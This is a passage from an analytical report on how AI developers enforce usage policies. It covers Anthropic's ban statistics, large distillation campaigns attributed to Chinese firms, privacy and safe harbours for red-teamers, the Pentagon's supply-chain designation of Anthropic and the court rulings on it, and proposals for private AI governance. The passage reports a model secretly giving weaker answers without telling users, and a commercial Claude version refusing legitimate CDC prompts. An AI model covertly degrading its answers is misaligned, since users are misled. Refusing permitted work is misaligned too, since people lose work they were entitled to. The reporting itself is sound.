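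The same problem affects rules that depend on consent or authority. Tracking an employee's location may be permitted only if she agreed to it, but the request can be identical whether or not she did. A fake endorsement from a politician is harmless if it is labelled as satire, but the label is added after the text leaves the developer's servers.

Agents may make some of this conduct visible to developers. If a Claude agent ranks the applications at 2:00 a.m. and emails the rejections at 2:01, the developer's records are strong evidence that nobody reviewed the ranking. A landlord who copies the ranking into a spreadsheet and sends the emails by hand leaves no such record. To check whether that landlord followed the review rule, a developer would have to audit the landlord's office, as clothing brands audit factories. Colorado's three-year record-keeping duty may make this easier for the state's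 attorney general, but it does not give Anthropic a right to see the records.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals twice a year. The most recent, in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), cover January to June 2026. The ban figures in the earlier rows come from Anthropic's February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The appeal figures for late 2025 are as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

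| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The increase could be due to more abuse, better detection, many more customers, or large numbers of fake accounts created by software. The totals also mix different offences, since Anthropic bans people for violating its usage policy, breaching its terms of service, or signing up from unsupported countries. Nobody can tell from the totals how many landlords, if any, lost an account for skipping a review.

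The number of accounts Anthropic banned doesn't show what share of violators it caught, because the total number that deserved a ban is unknown. If 12 million accounts deserved one in early 2026, Anthropic caught nearly all of them, assuming its bans were mostly right, but if 50 million did, it missed most. The company could improve estimates of the total by having people read a random sample of conversations that no classifier had flagged and publishing how many broke the rules.

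Appeals are only weak evidence of how often the company bans customers by mistake. The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, but the error rate is that low only if every wrongly banned customer appealed and won. Many surely gave up or opened an account with a competitor. Some appeals will also have been decided in a later period than the ban. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled, either because the company banned more innocent people or because its reviewers became more willing to admit errors.

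Child abuse material is easier to monitor, and the figures are more informative. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. About five in six came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of images that investigators already knew. A classifier found another 2,018 cases of new material. Developers have no comparable fingerprints for detecting violations such as a skipped tenant review.

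Threat reports give details that totals leave out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fake dating apps to surveillance of dissidents. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each case and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It also says it chose the cases because they were notable and new, so readers can't tell from them what typical misuse looks like or how often it succeeds. All but one of the published cases involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. This may be because the strongest models have better safeguards, or because nobody has found the violations involving them yet.

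Other developers disclose still less, on average. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Scores fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, replacing many indicators and raising the standard for others. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

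One of the index's main findings was that companies were more secretive about how people use their models after release, and what effects that has, than about most other topics. In 2024, several had used the index to explain for the first time how they enforced their policies. American companies scored somewhat higher than foreign ones in 2025, largely because they disclosed more about usage, impact and the ways they can be held to account.

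### Distillation, the rule developers most want to enforce

If developers can enforce any rule, it should be the ban on distillation, which means using their model's answers to train a rival model. The ban protects their own business, and every violation passes through their own systems because the rival has to get the answers from their model.

The evidence that developers can detect distillation is quite good. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might need. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own but suspicious when variations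 of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic's February accusation and the bans evidently didn't stop Moonshot or DeepSeek. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). It attributed another 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Moonshot's count alone exceeded the total Anthropic had given for three companies in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

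The deterrence condition helps explain why. A banned distiller loses an account but keeps the answers already saved, and may gain a competitive model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, built 10,750 training examples from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, used them to further train an Alibaba model, and published the method in a paper.

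Anthropic has since tried to reduce what distillers gain instead of raising the penalty. In October it reported early results from new safeguards that left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect. It said its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, though some honest developers had to update their software. If those results last, they will be better evidence that technical controls work than that the written ban does.

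### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies dated the campaigns to late 2024 and listed which models each company had targeted. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them.

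Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the agencies relied partly on private rules. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that they complained that the companies had violated American developers' terms of use. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and common technique, but objected to the scale and the unauthorised access.

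China rejected the accusation the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, called on the United States to stop making unfounded claims and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral method that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) objected that the advisory gave no evidence. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's request for comment. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers themselves face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work without permission.

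The two governments had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The counts of exchanges can't settle this disagreement because they don't show how much distillation improved any model.

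Some American commentators want the government to impose penalties that developers can't. An article in Just Security argues that private technical defences have been insufficient and proposes export restrictions and financial sanctions on the companies responsible. Sanctions could hurt a distiller far more than losing an account would. Commentary in Lawfare expressed doubt that an earlier White House plan, from April, would frighten Chinese developers.

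### Privacy and the honest tester

Closer monitoring would mean keeping more conversations for longer. Investigators need an account's history to tell a security engineer from a thief, and as the base-rate example shows, they would have to investigate many innocent people to find a few guilty ones. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. Stored conversations can leak, and governments can demand them. Anthropic acknowledges that law enforcement may request the content of users' conversations.

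Klyman warned in 2024 that strict enforcement could lead to privacy violations and more refusals of harmless requests. A developer can limit privacy violations by letting software do most of the checking, keeping only flagged conversations, and recording which employees open them. But the developer then has less evidence for detecting a policy violation that emerges slowly over many ordinary-looking requests.

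Secret safeguards can also mislead honest users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5, at its launch, gave weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling users. A researcher could have measured the weaker model's performance and published it as Fable's. After complaints, Anthropic made the switch visible and apologised. Its explanation for hiding the switch, quoted by Willison (2026), was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to build well, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Three months later the three US agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web pointed out that an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

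Independent safety researchers are especially exposed to enforcement, because testing whether a model will produce something dangerous looks like trying to obtain it. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", a 2024 paper published alongside an open letter on this subject, proposes two safe harbours. Under the legal one, developers would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical one, they would promise not to close those people's accounts, and could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies.

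The second promise matters more in practice, but American law offers little help with it. In 2022 federal prosecutors adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers with hacking, but the policy doesn't oblige a company to restore an account. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on generative AI from the law against breaking digital locks, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control of their own platforms.

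Anthropic allows some outside testing. It pays people who find flaws in its classifiers and gives access to government institutes and selected research groups. But its usage policy requires authorisation before anyone tries to bypass its safeguards, so the company decides who may test them.

A reasonable objection to a wider exemption is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Registration with a university or another outside body would make that harder, and developers could still block the most dangerous outputs for everyone. Registration would also reduce false alarms, because investigators would know in advance which suspicious accounts belonged to testers.

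## What happens when a government customer rejects the policy?

A private customer who dislikes Anthropic's usage policy can accept it or buy from another company. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, could also take official action against the company. When Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions in February 2026, the department declared it a risk to national security and told military contractors to stop dealing with it. Two federal courts have since ruled on these measures and reached opposite results.

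### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified work, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was already looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Both prohibitions were purely contractual.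 Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that he also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She thinks this covers refusals built into a model as well as contract terms.

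Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy some commercial location data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Human analysts could never go through all of it, but a model might use it to build a profile of each person.

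Two incidents added to the department's distrust. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use.

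Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

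The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk under two statutes. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

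### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive authority to hear challenges under one of the statutes.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older statute, which dates from 2010. She suspended all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

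The older statute covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise undermine it. Lin held that this refers to covert attacks and doesn't cover a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. Michael's risk memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped that claim after the company showed that it had no access to deployed models, then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that many IT suppliers could try that, and that the department tests each new model before using it.

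She also found procedural errors. The statute requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

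On the First Amendment, Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No one in the department had called the two restrictions a security risk in the roughly two years they had been in force. Michael's "very close" email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model made little sense if officials believed they were dealing with a saboteur. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, because the situation was not urgent.

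She did not order the department to buy Claude. It remained free to choose another supplier through the ordinary procedures.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in an archive of court cases, explains that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2 to 1.

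Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they stressed that the 2018 act applies to "any person", not only an adversary. The act covers the risk that such a person will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority read both verbs neutrally, defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a developer that openly trains its model to decline certain tasks does both. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

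Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California record includes a mild example from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The judges were concerned about far more serious failures, with "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

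The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation, but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. It also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude to find a narrower remedy. The majority thought the need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. It also saw no harm in the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic had since made its arguments to the department and lost.

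Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Judges often interpret a general word in a list by the specific words beside it. In the 2018 act, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson thought it required intentional subversion by deceptive means. A contractor that openly enforces its terms would then fall outside the definition. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

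### Why the courts disagreed

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2010 supply chain law | 2018 supply chain law |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can openly enforcing restrictions qualify? | No, the law concerns covert acts | Yes, whatever the motive |
| Why the department acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
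| Could notice wait until afterwards? | No, since nothing was urgent | Yes |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders | Left the designation in place |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about why officials acted and whether they had to hurry, which don't depend on the definitions, even though Michael's memo was central to both cases. Lin considered the designation together with the angry posts and the unauthorised ban on commercial dealings, which made retaliation easier to see. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a single designation and gave the department more deference on national security.

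The majority's reading is weak because it covers every leading developer: they all train their models to refuse some requests, so they all manipulate their products in this sense. At the oral argument in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), but in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Anthropic differs from its rivals in having refused the contract term, and a rival that later refused a similar term could presumably receive the same label.

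CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would agree. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In the California case, the government was expected to appeal, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026).

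For now, the D.C. ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and with defence contractors on non-military projects.

Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of the $200 million agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. A developer that refuses a government's terms may therefore have to consider how the government could harm its other sales, as well as the loss of the contract.

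### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. The agreement permits any lawful use. OpenAI said it was also consistent with the company's "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but the published wording tied these limits largely to existing law and policy.

The weapons limit, for instance, applies where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The main policy, a directive, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change should not loosen the limit. Tillipman points out that nobody can assess that claim without the full text, which OpenAI has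 not published.

The surveillance limit changed within days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted new wording that prohibits the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services. Altman admitted that the original deal had been "rushed".

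Tillipman sees two problems with the new wording. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which may let the government decide what the limit means, and it covers only intentional surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign group's contacts and the answer included profiles of 200 Americans, the department could say that it never intended to monitor them.

OpenAI has better means of checking compliance than Anthropic, which could not see the prompts. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls its own classifiers and monitoring, and that employees with security clearances stay involved. If this description is right, OpenAI has some ability to see whether the department keeps to its terms, though those terms are looser than Anthropic's were. The public can't verify either company's limits. It is also unclear which provision would take precedence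 if OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful request. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped that the government would put up with the safeguards in order to use good models.

xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems in February, shortly before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allows any lawful government purpose. It is said to state that Google's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give the company no right to veto lawful operations. If so, Google's limits are closer to a statement of intent than to the prohibitions that Anthropic wanted.

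Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep AI out of either use. Hegseth had told the company in February that he had plenty of other suppliers, and the later agreements suggest he was right.

### When a supplier can restrict a government's use

American procurement law doesn't prevent suppliers from proposing use restrictions. Federal agencies normally buy commercial software under the same licence as everyone else, if it complies with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Some common terms fail this test. An agency generally can't promise to cover a supplier's unlimited future losses, because that could commit money Congress has not approved. An indemnity clause like the one in Meta's Llama licence would therefore be largely useless against the Defense Department.

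The practical effect of a valid restriction depends on the type of contract. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses. Under these contracts, the government can usually cancel whenever it likes. It can often order changes without the supplier's consent, though normally not for commercial products. If the two sides disagree about what the contract allows, the supplier typically has to keep working and claim money later.

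Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction", an arrangement outside the standard federal procurement rules that the Defense Department often uses for prototypes. The parties negotiate nearly everything, including how to settle disputes. A supplier with a strong bargaining position can obtain tight restrictions this way, but it may have no remedy if it doesn't negotiate one.

Much of the military's use of Claude came through Palantir, a defence software company that had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which runs on classified networks. Anthropic's terms bound Palantir, and Palantir had its own contract with the department. The department was in a similar position to a landlord who uses Claude through a screening firm's software, except that Anthropic cannot realistically ask Palantir to cut off the military.

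The supplier would have weak remedies even for a clear breach. Courts seldom order the federal government to perform a contract. If an agency infringes a copyright, the owner can sue for money but can't get an injunction. The supplier might be able to terminate the agreement, but by then the prohibited use has happened. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told the military to stop. She thinks technical controls, such as OpenAI's classifiers, could be more effective than contract terms because they can block a use before it occurs.

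The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a danger for suppliers that did not exist when Anthropic signed its agreement. Henderson observed that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. A supplier might therefore be safer from that designation if it could not enforce its restrictions.

### Proposed rules on the same uses

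Tillipman calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract" because individual agreements set rules that she thinks should come from Congress and the courts. This is close to substitution, although here the government helps write the rules. Such agreements bind only the companies that sign them, and the parties can amend them without public debate, as OpenAI and the department did in March.

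By March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, had drafted a clause that would extend the Hegseth memo's approach beyond defence. The clause would require AI suppliers to permit any lawful government purpose and would bar their systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Under it, a federal housing agency could presumably use Claude to rank applicants for subsidised flats without the human review that Anthropic requires of the Denver landlord, unless a law required that review.

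In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced a bill that would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to monitor Americans en masse, to kill without human authorisation or to launch nuclear weapons. If Congress passed it, the two uses that Anthropic refused would become largely unlawful, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them automatically. The department could then keep its standard wording, and Anthropic would have little reason to object.

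### Whose decision is it?

The department's first argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a programme's funding, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If a handful of companies supply the best models and each sets its own conditions, their preferences will partly determine what the armed forces can do. The department also argues that commanders need to know in advance whether their equipment will work. An aircraft manufacturer does not approve targets, and an officer who had to phone a software company during an operation would in effect be asking its permission. Katsas and Rao agreed that balancing the risks of the new technology was for the president and the defence secretary.

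Anthropic can reply that a use may be lawful only because legislators have not considered it yet. Existing surveillance law assumes that somebody has to read what the government collects, and that need for human readers used to protect people without any statute saying so. Anthropic is also well placed to know when Claude is unreliable. A company that thinks its product will kill the wrong people in a particular use has a good reason not to sell it for that use, even if the buyer accepts the risk. Amodei acknowledged that military decisions belong to the department and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

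These two positions are easier to reconcile than the public quarrel suggested. Anthropic can refuse to sell its product without restrictions, and the department can then decline to buy it. The positions conflict mainly when the military already depends on the product and can't replace it quickly. That is a good reason to settle the limits before deployment and to allow a transition period if the parties later disagree.

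That argument is much weaker as a reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude in its unrelated civilian business. Anthropic clearly had the better case on that point, and the government didn't defend the ban in court. The department's best evidence for its fear of a corporate veto is Michael's account of the December meeting. If Anthropic expected officials to call for approval in real time, the fear was reasonable, although Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions.

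### The clause for government customers

Anthropic's public usage policy would rule out much ordinary military work. Anthropic forbids users to develop or operate software for targeting or fire control, and it lists "battlefield management" among the prohibited forms of tracking. It can serve a defence ministry only under an exception in the policy's introduction, which lets it sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to certain government customers' "public mission and legal authorities". It can do this only if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses.

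The exception leaves the final decision with Anthropic, which Hegseth said could not have it. A government customer may get much looser terms than a landlord, but only after Anthropic has judged those terms safe enough. The department wanted the law to be the only limit.

The clause does not mention mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, so it does not commit Anthropic to the two limits it went to court over. It also does not require the company to publish its agreements with governments. Anthropic could give up either limit in a future contract without changing its public policy, and outsiders might learn of it only through a leak or another lawsuit.

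## Should private rules govern AI under public supervision?

Anthropic's exception for government customers lets a private company decide which usage limits to lift for a defence ministry. Some people who agree with the limits still object to a company making that decision. Critics want legislatures to write such rules, while several recent proposals would let government-licensed private bodies write or check them.

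### The objection to unelected rule-makers

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a law student at Harvard, uses the term "reverse regulation" for private firms dictating how public institutions may use a critical technology. He thinks that Anthropic's two limits on military use are right and that the Pentagon's retaliation was an abuse of power. But he objects that nobody elected Anthropic's leaders and that the public cannot hold them to account for the terms they set.

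He also thinks such limits are fragile, because a new chief executive or board could quietly revise them. When Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gantt expected a stock market listing to make costly limits even harder to keep, because the company would then answer to public shareholders.

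His most serious charge is that private limits displace public ones. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, those terms would have taken effect without a hearing or a vote, and voters would have learned less about the administration's plans for military AI. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and Congress passed a surveillance law in 1978.

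The Pentagon dispute fits this account fairly well. Anthropic's limits had been in force for about two years before it began, and Senator Slotkin introduced her bill on the same uses within weeks of it. But Congress has not passed the bill, so exposure doesn't guarantee a law. In the meantime, private limits may protect people who have no statutory protection.

Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that the most consequential decisions about AI use are made in contract negotiations instead of legislatures and international forums. Nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research all have binding treaties, however imperfect, but AI has none.

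Ordinary usage policies raise the same problem. The Pentagon could at least negotiate with Anthropic and then switch to OpenAI, but the sixty applicants for the Denver flat can't negotiate with a developer or switch to another one.

### Speed, borders and expertise

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark accept much of this objection. Clark's role at Anthropic gives him an interest in the answer. They describe a "democratic deficit" when industry writes rules that involve choices about values. But they also see a "technical deficit" in government, which struggles to turn its aims into requirements for systems whose behaviour even their designers cannot fully predict. Governments find it hard to recruit the engineers who build AI and know most about how it fails, and public agencies give them little reward for inventing new methods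 of control.

Private rules are also easier to apply across borders. Governments tried for twenty years from 1992 to harmonise their rules on medical devices and failed, largely because they could not coordinate changes to their laws. Anthropic can apply a new usage policy to its customers in many countries on the same day.

Hadfield and Clark's own account of China suggests that the argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because a government can evidently write detailed technical rules quickly if it wants to. The Chinese government's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by February 2024 a standards committee had turned them into numerical tests, which require a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. A one-party state can skip much of the debate, though, and nobody yet knows how these tests affect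 the quality and cost of the models.

Hadfield and Clark are more convincing about which rules private bodies are suited to write. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats. Its engineers needed little democratic oversight because everybody agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. A 2021 industry standard on bias in AI is different, because people disagree about what counts as unfair, and courts and legislatures normally settle such disputes.

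Usage policies contain both kinds of rule. Few people would demand a vote on Anthropic's ban on using its models to make nerve agents. But whether a campaign may use AI to send personalised messages to voters is a political question, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently answer it differently.

### Ball's licensed certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes giving developers protection from some lawsuits in exchange for submitting to private certifiers. He wrote it as a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI.

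These lawsuits are tort claims, in which people sue over injuries or lost property. Ball thinks they are a poor way to govern customers' misuse of AI. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and he would treat AI developers similarly. He also worries that juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, and that victims would sue the richest company involved instead of the most culpable one.

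Under his proposal, a legislature would first create a commission to license private certifiers that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. Each developer could choose a certifier or stay out of the system. The certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. While the certificate lasted, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

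The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the certifier could withdraw it from a developer that stopped complying. The commission would audit the certifiers, renew their licences periodically, and revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to cheat a pensioner out of $50,000. The pensioner could try to find and sue the criminal but could not sue the developer, even if a jury would have found its safeguards careless. Ball suggests possible compromises. The protection could apply only to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage, or the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

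A rejected tenant could still bring a discrimination claim, because the protection does not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes. If legislators also wanted certifiers to address bias, Ball would add matching protection from civil rights claims. Tenants might then get better-tested software but lose the ability to bring a discrimination claim against its developer.

### Regulatory markets

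Hadfield and Clark would make private oversight compulsory, an idea they first described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because each would have to meet the government's outcome to keep its licence.

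The longest example concerns biological weapons. A government panel of experts would license companies that do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its tests justified high confidence that even the best current attacks could not make a model useful to bioterrorists. Developers of the most capable models would have to hire a licensed company by a fixed date, whether or not they released the models' weights.

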